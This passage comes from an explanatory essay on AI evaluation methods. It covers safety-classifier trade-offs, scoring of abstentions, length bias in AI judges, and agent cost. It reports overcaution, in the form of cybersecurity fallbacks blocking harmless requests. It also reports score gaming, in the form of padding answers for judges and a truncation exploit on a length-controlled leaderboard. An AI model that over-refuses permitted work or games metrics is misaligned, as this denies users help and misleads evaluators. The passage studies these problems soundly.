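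The announcement gives no miss rate from before or after the update. Anthropic reported only that it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. The 85% fall in fallbacks could come from better detection or from a higher threshold, as the fall in false alarms did for the mathematics checkers discussed earlier. The new rules may also allow requests that the old ones prohibited, in which case answering them would no longer count as a miss.

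Anthropic says that the classifier now detects subtler differences, and also shows its boundary moving into what had been a safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless. If that margin contained few dangerous requests, the update may have reduced protection only slightly. The published drop in fallbacks is not enough to confirm this, because a classifier that had stopped working would have reduced fallbacks by 100%.

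Public discussion has focused on how often users encounter interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeated the 85% figure in September and added that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It described these interventions as a major complaint among developers, and the founder of one company said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* also reports that cybersecurity fallbacks are less frequent on Claude Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Opus 5's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a harmless request can trigger a fallback because of a document the user didn't write.

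Launch documents contain figures on protection, but these often come from different tests than the figures on disruption to ordinary use. For Fable 5, Anthropic cited an outside partner's finding that the model complied with none of the harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, while the fallback rate came from ordinary sessions. Together, these figures don't show how many harmless cybersecurity requests the same settings would block. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 5 comes closer, since it tested malicious and harmless requests in the same coding tool.

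A company may have good reasons to keep the details of a biology classifier's misses secret, since they could help an attacker. It could still run the old and new classifiers on one private set of dangerous and harmless requests, labelled under the same rules, and publish how often each classifier missed dangerous requests and blocked harmless ones. It would need to count separately the requests that only the new rules allow, so that a change of policy didn't look like an improvement in detection.

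## How should wrong answers and "I don't know" be scored together?

A model may also say it doesn't know the answer, which is often what the user would want. Most tests give no credit for this. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so an abstention and a wrong answer both earn zero, and guessing can raise the score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam with no deductions for errors, where a student who leaves a blank loses a chance at a mark. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit at most. On four-option tests such as MMLU, a model that picks at random averages 0.25 points per question, while one that abstains gets nothing (Ravikumar, 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"*).

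Suppose models X, Y and Z and a model that never answers each take a test of 100 questions:

| | X | Y | Z | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 | 95 | 0 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | 95% | 0% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60% | 83% | 95% | undefined |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 20% | 100% | 0% |

X beats Y on accuracy, although it gives four times as many wrong answers. Y has higher accuracy on the questions it attempts, but a model could get 100% on that measure by answering only the question it was surest of.

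The hallucination rate in the table is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. Z never abstains, so its rate is 100%, the same as X's, even though it gives only 5 wrong answers, fewer than X or Y.

This happens because the denominator is the number of questions each model failed to answer correctly. A false-positive rate avoids this problem because its denominator is the same set of clean items for every system. Suppose Y learned the answers to 30 of the 40 questions it had declined. With 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 abstentions, its hallucination rate would rise from 20% to 50% with no new errors. The rate gives some information about how a model behaves when it doesn't know an answer, but it is a poor guide to how many false statements a user will see.

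### Three numbers from one test

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy, the hallucination rate and a combined score for its Omniscience benchmark. The benchmark asks short factual questions on 42 topics, and the model has no search tools. The instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each response as correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, compute:

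- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. X would score 20, Y 40 and Z 90. The table shows some of the 2025 results. Figures marked "about" were calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Index |
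|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate of the four but still gives more wrong answers than right ones. Grok 4 and GPT-5 have the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gives about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions.

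Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that no model came close to never answering. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

Scores are now much higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised set of 3,000 questions introduced in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score (the new name for the index) of 67. It ran with its default fallback, so a different model may have supplied some of the answers. The two figures imply that about 12% of questions were answered incorrectly. Dividing that by the 21% of questions not answered correctly gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

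Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore gives wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, far fewer than Fable. But its net score is below the top three, so it can't have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Choosing between Fable and Gemini requires deciding how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

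### From a penalty to a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how wrong answers will count. The instructions would give a confidence target *t* and say that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

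This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer when its confidence is above *t* and abstain otherwise. The same reasoning gives the cost-minimising threshold for flags. Conversely, a penalty of *k* points corresponds to a confidence target of *k* / (1 + *k*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence target | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 50 | 95 |
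| 1/3 | 25% | 46.7 | 46.7 | 93.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 40 | 90 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 80% | −100 | 10 | 75 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | −40 | 50 |

(Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

X and Y tie when 60 − 40*k* = 50 − 10*k*, which gives a penalty of 1/3 and a target of 25%. To see why, suppose that both models gave the same answers to the 60 questions that Y attempted. X then got 10 of the other 40 right, or 25%. Those extra answers help a user who accepts a 25% chance of being right, but harm one who wants better odds. Plain accuracy sets the penalty to zero, so it credits X for the 10 extra right answers and deducts nothing for the 30 extra wrong ones.

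A model's total is positive only if its accuracy on attempted questions exceeds the target. Y's accuracy is 83%, so it scores above zero at a target of 80% and below zero at 90%, where abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The same is true of Fable 5.2 on Omniscience. With 79% right and 12% wrong, it would score about −29 at the 90% target's penalty of 9. It might have abstained more often if the instructions had set that target, but it was told only that a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

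### A penalty the systems didn't know about

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial products that search a customer's documents and answer from what they find. They scored the answers with a penalty of 4, equivalent to a target of 80%, but didn't tell the systems about it because they wanted to measure how readily each product abstains as sold. Each system received the same 1,000 documents and answered the same 1,000 factual questions three times. A language model without documents was the baseline.

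The researchers had collected one document per question, but 18 of the documents turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these 18 questions as "canaries", on which a system that relies on its documents should abstain. They deducted 4 points for any answer to a canary, even a correct one, because it must have come from the model's training instead of the documents.

| System | Accuracy | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted questions | Canaries answered | Score per question |
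|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
| No documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | exempt | −1.933 |

Gemini has the highest accuracy, but OpenAI has the highest score. The three products are almost equally accurate when they answer, so they differ mostly in how often they abstain. OpenAI's lead over Gemini in score was not quite statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

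Much of that gap comes from the canary rule, which changes the score for a correct answer to a canary from +1 to −4. Gemini gave 33 such answers, and OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai gave 6 each. The table shows the scores with the rule, followed by scores recalculated from the published counts with those answers counted as correct.

| Penalty | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.925 / 0.929 | 0.916 / 0.938 | 0.840 / 0.844 |
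| 2 | 0.904 / 0.910 | 0.875 / 0.908 | 0.815 / 0.821 |
| 4 | 0.862 / 0.872 | 0.793 / 0.848 | 0.767 / 0.777 |
| 9 | 0.757 / 0.777 | 0.588 / 0.698 | 0.645 / 0.665 |

With the rule, OpenAI leads at every penalty and Gemini falls to last place at a penalty of 9. Without it, Gemini leads at a penalty of 1, practically ties with OpenAI at 2, and stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai at every penalty. OpenAI's lead at a penalty of 1 therefore depends on the rule, but the paper by do Rosario and colleagues presents its lead at every penalty as a sign that the result is robust.

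One argument for the rule is that a law firm asking about its own contracts wants answers from those contracts, which a model's training data is unlikely to contain. A system that answers without support from the contracts would probably invent something, though the study didn't test private documents. But a correct answer from the wrong source and a false answer are different failures, and a buyer learns more from the separate canary rate than from a score that combines them. That rate is based on only 18 questions, which is enough to distinguish Gemini from the other two but not to rank those two.

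CustomGPT.ai answered the fewest canaries but has the lowest score of the three products, because it also abstained 289 times on questions the documents could answer. In 258 of these cases, its search had returned no sources. Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, and they released their logs so others can check the results. After the test, they also found that only their own product had no instruction to decline when the documents lacked an answer, so the abstention rates don't come from identical conditions.

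### Who chooses the penalty?

The penalty for a wrong answer determines how many right answers it cancels out, and no single value suits everyone. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which depends on the application and the user. They argue that even an arbitrary penalty is fair if the instructions state it, because every model can then adjust to it and one model may be the best at every penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model cautious enough for a penalty of 9 will lose points at a penalty of 1 by abstaining too often.

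The retrieval study did not follow this advice. That is reasonable for a buyer's test, since customers rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, but it makes the scores depend on how well each product's default caution matches the researchers' chosen penalty of 4.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of Omniscience could reduce its penalty for wrong answers from 1 to 0.5, which would lower the implied target from 50% to 33%. Readers can already apply their own penalty, because subtracting the current net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

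In some composite scores, the penalty for wrong answers is hard to see. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives Omniscience accuracy 10% of the weight in the Intelligence Index and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest, turning one abstention into a right answer adds 0.1 points to the index, and turning it into a wrong answer subtracts 5/40, or 0.125. The implied penalty is 1.25 times the reward for a right answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 56% confident. For a model with 95 right answers and 5 abstentions, a wrong answer subtracts 5/5, or 1 point, which implies a penalty of 10 and a confidence target of 91%. The target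 is higher for the more accurate model because the hallucination rate has a smaller denominator, which seems undesirable.

A high penalty also needs a reliable answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU's questions. A perfect model marked wrong on all of those questions would still have an accuracy of 93.5%, but it would score only 35 out of 100 at a penalty of 9.

Ravikumar distinguishes abstentions caused by doubt about the answer from refusals on safety grounds, and wants tests to score them separately. The grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues published count both as "not attempted". A model whose safeguards blocked biology questions could therefore appear to abstain because it was unsure of the answers.

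### Can a model follow a stated target?

Stating a target helps only if the model changes its behaviour in response. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration and suggest testing it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at several targets. They leave open whether existing models have it.

Training with a single penalty for wrong answers doesn't teach a model to adjust to different confidence targets. A model trained with a penalty of 1 learns to answer when it is more than 50% confident, and a user who needs it to be 90% confident would have to retrain it or find another model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) describes an earlier attempt to train one model for all targets by varying the target in the prompt and changing the penalty to match. The model's hallucination rate hardly changed with the target.

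He and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers are right and four are wrong:

- With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the adjusted rewards are 1 and −1.
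- With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9. The average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the adjusted rewards are again 1 and −1.

The penalty has disappeared, and nothing leads the model to treat the two targets differently. The size of the penalty can affect training only when a single group includes right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

The researchers removed the division. Because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, questions with high targets then began to dominate the training. The researchers therefore scaled down all the rewards at high targets, gradually strengthening the effect during training. This scaling doesn't change whether answering is better than abstaining, because it multiplies every reward for a question by the same positive number.

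When the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, a model with 4 billion parameters trained with the new method increased its abstentions from about 19% to 49% of questions, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose from about 68% to 81%, well short of the 90% target. Models trained with a fixed penalty or with the earlier method barely changed. On competition mathematics, wrong answers fell much faster than right ones as the target rose, so the model was not abstaining at random. Changing the target can therefore give one model many operating points.

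The results were much worse for factual recall. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, answered from memory on SimpleQA-Verified, the question set from the retrieval study. Across ten targets from 0% to 90%, its accuracy on attempted questions fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, compared with 45 for a model that is always wrong. The larger model's average score was below zero on both SimpleQA-Verified and Omniscience, so it would have scored higher by never answering. He and colleagues trained their models on mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts, which may not have taught the models to recognise when they lack an obscure fact.

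## How can quality be separated from length?

Longer answers tend to get higher grades on tasks such as explaining a diagnosis or reviewing a program, where graders have to judge prose instead of counting wrong answers to short factual questions. Human and AI judges who compare two answers often prefer the longer one. If graders instead use a list of points that a good answer should contain, a longer answer has more chances to include them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives this as a reason for adjusting the company's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice that uses such lists, and warns that long answers can raise scores without making a model safer or more useful.

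In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on short texts. Four language models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four AI judges compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 to 14 words longer than losers. The judges may have been right, since a few extra words can hold a finding that the other summary left out. The study had no human verdicts to check the judges' choices against.

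### Padding and truncation

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tests whether judges respond to length or to content, using two kinds of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, a model expanded a short answer without adding facts, raising the average length from 64 words to 178. In another 25, Soumik truncated a full answer of about 485 words to about 182. A judge that favors length alone will choose the longer version in both tests, while one that responds to content will choose the complete answer over the truncated one but have no reason to prefer the padded answer to the short original.

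The first two results columns show the percentage of verdicts that favored the longer answer minus the percentage that favored the shorter one.

| Judge | Padded pairs, simple prompt | Padded pairs, step-by-step reasoning | Complete answer preferred to truncated one, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 | +46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +32 | 100% |
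| GPT-4o | −4 | +26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +6 | 100% |

With the simple prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models tended to prefer padded answers. Claude favoured the unpadded answers by six pairs out of 50 and GPT-4o by two, but both margins are too small to distinguish from no preference. All five judges nearly always recognised the complete answer, so even those that preferred padding were not judging by length alone.

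Asking the judges to reason before deciding increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five. It also raised every judge's agreement with human verdicts on a separate set of conversations, though only slightly except for Claude, whose agreement rose from 58% to 65%. A judge can therefore agree more with humans while also favoring padding more.

The test has only 50 pairs, and in 16 of them the "expanded" answer came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored those 16 pairs by actual length, but they don't test padding as intended. One model wrote all the padded answers, and newer judges may behave differently.

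Whether a preference for length is a bias depends on whether the extra words help the reader. On MedArena, a site for comparing models on medical questions, Stanford HAI found that "depth and detail" was the most common reason users gave for preferring an answer, at 32%. A longer answer may help someone who couldn't follow the short version, even if it adds no new facts. But someone who wanted a single line may prefer the truncated answer, and a judge that always rewards completeness would get that preference wrong.

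### Publishing or capping the length

The simplest remedy is to publish the average length next to the score. On HealthBench, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 with answers averaging 4,222 characters, and GPT-5 scored 63.1 with 2,904. Most readers can judge without a formula whether 1.1 points justify 45% more text. The choice is harder between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 55.6 with 1,764 characters.

Another option is to make every system write to the same length. Zarei and colleagues asked for summaries 10% as long as the article, but the share of first drafts within a tenth of that target ranged from only 7% for GLM-4.5-Air to 60% for GPT-OSS-120b. They therefore had a program count the words in each draft and send it back with the count until it fitted, which worked for 796 of the 800 summaries.

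With the cap in place, the longer summary won about 57% of decided comparisons, down from 74%, and winners were only about one word longer on average. But when the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't see much difference in quality.

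A length cap also changes the test, which then shows which model writes best at a given length but not how long its answers would otherwise be. That suits summaries, where users often have a limit in mind. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues for stating the desired length in requests more generally, because many questions leave it undefined. A single cap would work badly for medical questions, because some need one sentence and others need a page.

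### Subtracting a penalty

OpenAI lets its models choose their own length on HealthBench and corrects the score afterwards:

adjusted score = raw score − rate × (characters − 2,000) / 500

A length adjustment for HealthBench scores subtracts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. The rate is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on its hard subset and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' questions. The models' prompts don't include details of the penalty.

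| Model | Raw HealthBench score | Average characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |

Of the eight models that OpenAI lists, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted one. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-5.1 under any length penalty above 0.42 points per 500 characters, about a seventh of the penalty OpenAI uses, so the order of those two is robust. The order of GPT-5 and Sol is not robust, because Sol would overtake GPT-5 at a penalty of about 3.3 points, only slightly above OpenAI's. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment doesn't change the order of the eight models.

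OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company set the rates by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and measuring how the score changed with length. The rate for a test is therefore roughly how much 500 more characters raised those models' scores on it. It is still an exchange rate in the sense used for composite scores, but it is based on measurement rather than taste.

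Models from other companies may gain more or less from extra text than OpenAI's models do, but the same rates are now used to adjust their scores. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies OpenAI's formula to a medical model and gives adjusted scores on the hard subset of 25.3 for KMed-31B and 41.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates their average response lengths at about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, respectively. Undoing the adjustment gives raw scores of roughly 42 and 39, so KMed-31B was slightly ahead before the correction and 16 points behind after it. Because the correction changes the result so much, it matters whether extra text raises KMed-31B's score at the same rate as it does for OpenAI's models, and the adjusted scores can't show that.

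*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates the rate for its length adjustment from its own runs at several verbosity settings. It also gives zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, both before and after the adjustment. Otherwise, a dangerous answer would earn points for being short.

Developers can also use a published length penalty to decide how long answers should be. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating medical agents, reports average grading scores of 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for answers of 4,000 to 5,000. Deducting the HealthBench Professional penalty at the middle of each range gives about 0.67 and 0.64, so the shorter range scores higher. The developers instructed the system to aim for that range, and the average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789. Answers under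 2,000 characters scored only 0.47, which suggests that cutting further would have removed content the graders were looking for.

### Estimating the score at equal length

A regression can estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, gives a model 805 instructions, and an AI judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

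Their correction fits this equation to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of a win = model term + *φ* × tanh(*d*) + instruction term

The model term represents the model's quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The difference in length, *d*, is measured in standard deviations. Tanh levels off, so an extra paragraph counts for less when an answer is already much longer than the baseline's. The coefficient *φ* shows how strongly length affects the verdicts on that model. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero, convert the remaining log-odds to probabilities and average them over the instructions.

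Suppose the model term is −0.2, *φ* is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, which brings the log-odds to 0.41 and the win rate to 60%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.2 and the win rate is 45%, so the model seems worse than the baseline instead of better.

The correction moved many models on the leaderboard of March 2024. The baseline's average length was 2,049.

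| Model | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | Up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | Up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | Up 5 |
| Contextual AI's Mistral model | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | Down 8 |

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The correlation also measures agreement with people, who may themselves prefer longer answers.

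The correction reduced the effect of prompts on GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, shrinking its range from 41 points to 10. Results for weaker models were mixed. GPT-3.5's win rate ranged from 7.4% to 12.8% before the correction and from 15.8% to 22.0% after it, so the range grew slightly in points but shrank relative to the win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that changing the requested length could still move one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%.

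The regression also allowed a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted many wins at equal length, so the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of *φ* lowered it to 12.2%.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, introduced a similar adjustment called style control in 2024. Its rankings come from a statistical model in which the log-odds that one chatbot beats another equal the difference between their strengths. Style control adds terms for differences in response length and in the use of headings, bold text and lists. The coefficients of these terms are the same for every chatbot, so the strengths compare chatbots as if their responses had the same style. When Arena applied style control,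 GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Stanford HAI's analysis of MedArena can control for length and style in the same way.

Neither the penalty nor the regression distinguishes padding from information. Suppose a model adds 500 characters to its HealthBench answers to warn about drug interactions and gains three points on average. The adjustment subtracts 2.99 points, so the model's adjusted score barely rises even though its answers now include the warning. An otherwise identical model that added 500 characters of repetition would gain nothing and lose the same 2.99 points, so the first model would still be three points ahead after adjustment. Added text raises the adjusted score only if it gains more points per character than the average text used to set the rate.

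The same thing happens in the regression if a model's longer answers win more often because they are more complete. *φ* absorbs that advantage, and setting the length term to zero removes it. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reader wants to compare answers as if they were equally long. For someone who reads every word of a medical answer, the raw score may be more accurate, which is a good reason to publish both the raw and adjusted scores, as OpenAI does.

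### Longer critiques and false accusations

When one critique is longer than another, it usually raises more objections. A reviewer that lists ten possible problems is more likely than one that lists three to name the real problem, but also more likely to object to something that is fine.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, using CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then rated critiques of the programs on whether they caught the inserted bug, missed anything severe, or contained a trivial complaint or an invented problem. Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but longer critiques also contained more invented problems and trivial complaints.

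Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the humans typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues thought the humans caught fewer mainly because their reviews were shorter. The humans also made far fewer spurious complaints.

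CriticGPT's makers could choose a point on this trade-off without retraining it, by means of a search:

1. They force the model to begin a comment by quoting a passage of the code, and sample four continuations.
2. A reward model, trained to predict the contractors' ratings, picks the best two.
3. They force another comment onto each of these and repeat the selection, for four rounds and 28 critiques in all.
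4. From all 28, they choose the critique with the highest value of reward + bonus × number of quoted passages.

The bonus sets how much reward a critique can give up for each additional comment. A critique with three comments and a reward of 2.0 ties with one that has five comments and a reward of 1.5 when the bonus is 0.25 per comment, and a higher bonus selects the longer critique. The four settings tested gave averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages. Higher settings produced more comprehensive critiques with more spurious claims, much as lowering a classifier's threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate.

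CriticGPT's developers used the four-passage setting by default but did not know which setting was best for training. To find out, they would have had to train a separate system with the critiques from each setting, which was too expensive. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments did better than the model alone at any setting, because they often deleted comments, which reduced spurious claims. Their critiques were still about as comprehensive as the model's.

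CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second raters rated 6% of such answers similarly low. The reports were therefore informative, but about three-quarters of them did not reveal a serious fault.

Current AI reviewers differ greatly in how many errors they find per comment. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran six models in OpenAIReview, a program that checks research papers passage by passage. The table pairs each model's average number of comments on a set of conference papers with its recall of errors that the researchers planted in other papers.

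| Model | Comments per paper | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.9 | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.1 | 55.8% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 4.5 | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.6 | 45.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 33.0% |

The number of comments is a poor guide to recall across models. Four models wrote around 13 comments per paper, but their recall ranged from 33% to 68%, and Grok-4.1-Fast caught nearly as many errors as DeepSeek with about a third as many comments. The number of comments doesn't measure false positives either, since a weak paper warrants many comments. Users of a public version of OpenAIReview liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, and complained mostly about false positives and trivial points.

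### How many facts should an answer contain?

Length also affects factual error counts. OpenAI reports that, on conversations where users had reported errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. The newer model made more claims per answer. For example, if 5% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error. If 4% of claims are wrong and the answer has 13 claims, the chance is 41%. A reader who needs an answer without any errors is then no better off, even though each claim is more reliable.

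A score for long factual answers that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2024, F1@K, rewards both the accuracy of the claims and their number. It splits an answer into separate facts and checks each one. If *S* facts are supported by evidence and *N* are not, then:

- Precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)
- Recall at *K* = *S* / *K*, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = the harmonic mean of the two, or zero if *S* is zero

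Nobody can list every fact that a good answer to an open question might include, so *K* stands in for the number a reader wants. Suppose three models answer the same question:

| Answer | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Precision | *K* = 20 | *K* = 40 | *K* = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 1 | 95% | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 45 | 5 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Long | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

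The short answer ranks first when *K* is 20, and the long answer ranks first when *K* is 80. An evaluator who sets *K* to 80 is in effect asking for long answers and accepting 20 unsupported facts in exchange.

Once an answer has *K* supported facts, however, adding more can't raise its recall but doesn't lower its score either, so *K* doesn't cap length. If the medium answer grew to 450 supported and 50 unsupported facts, its precision would still be 90% and its score at a *K* of 40 would still be 0.95, despite ten times as many errors for the reader. Recall at *K* also counts supported facts regardless of their importance, so a model that falls short of *K* can raise its score with true but obvious statements. An evaluator who uses F1@K therefore still needs to report length, or at least the number of unsupported facts in each answer.

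## How should accuracy be read against money and computing effort?

Spending more on an AI agent can often raise its accuracy, much as a longer written answer can score higher. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The extra money can pay for new attempts after a failure, longer reasoning before each step, or other agents to share the work. If a leaderboard shows only accuracy, a system may rank first because its developers paid for more attempts.

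Retrying works best when the agent can check its own answers. Suppose each attempt at a task costs $1 and has an independent 60% chance of success, and a reliable test shows whether it worked. An agent that makes up to five attempts and stops at the first success solves 1 − 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or 99%, of tasks at an average cost of $1.65. Without a test, the agent could make all five attempts and take the majority answer. If each task has two possible answers, this raises accuracy to 68% and costs $5. Real gains from retrying are usually smaller, because an agent that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again.

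Teams of agents also multiply the cost, often without improving accuracy. In the *PACE* comparisons from the first section, 74% of teams were no more accurate than a simpler baseline.

### Simple baselines and the case for a cost column

The argument for controlling cost in agent evaluations comes largely from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*. They tested three published coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests. When their code failed a test, the agents debugged it, explored alternatives or reflected on the mistake. The researchers compared them with much simpler strategies:

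- Retry: run the same model up to five times, until the code passes the example tests.
- Warming: do the same, but make the model's output more random with each attempt.
- Escalation: start with a cheap model and move to more expensive ones after a failure.

The most accurate agent was not significantly better than warming. The agents Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and the third agent, LATS, cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than a version of LDB that used GPT-3.5, and it cost less than half as much.

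Kapoor and colleagues conclude that even researchers who don't care about money should control for cost, because otherwise they can't tell whether a clever design raised accuracy or extra attempts would have done the same. HumanEval's problems are easy, though, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and reflection may help more on harder ones.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

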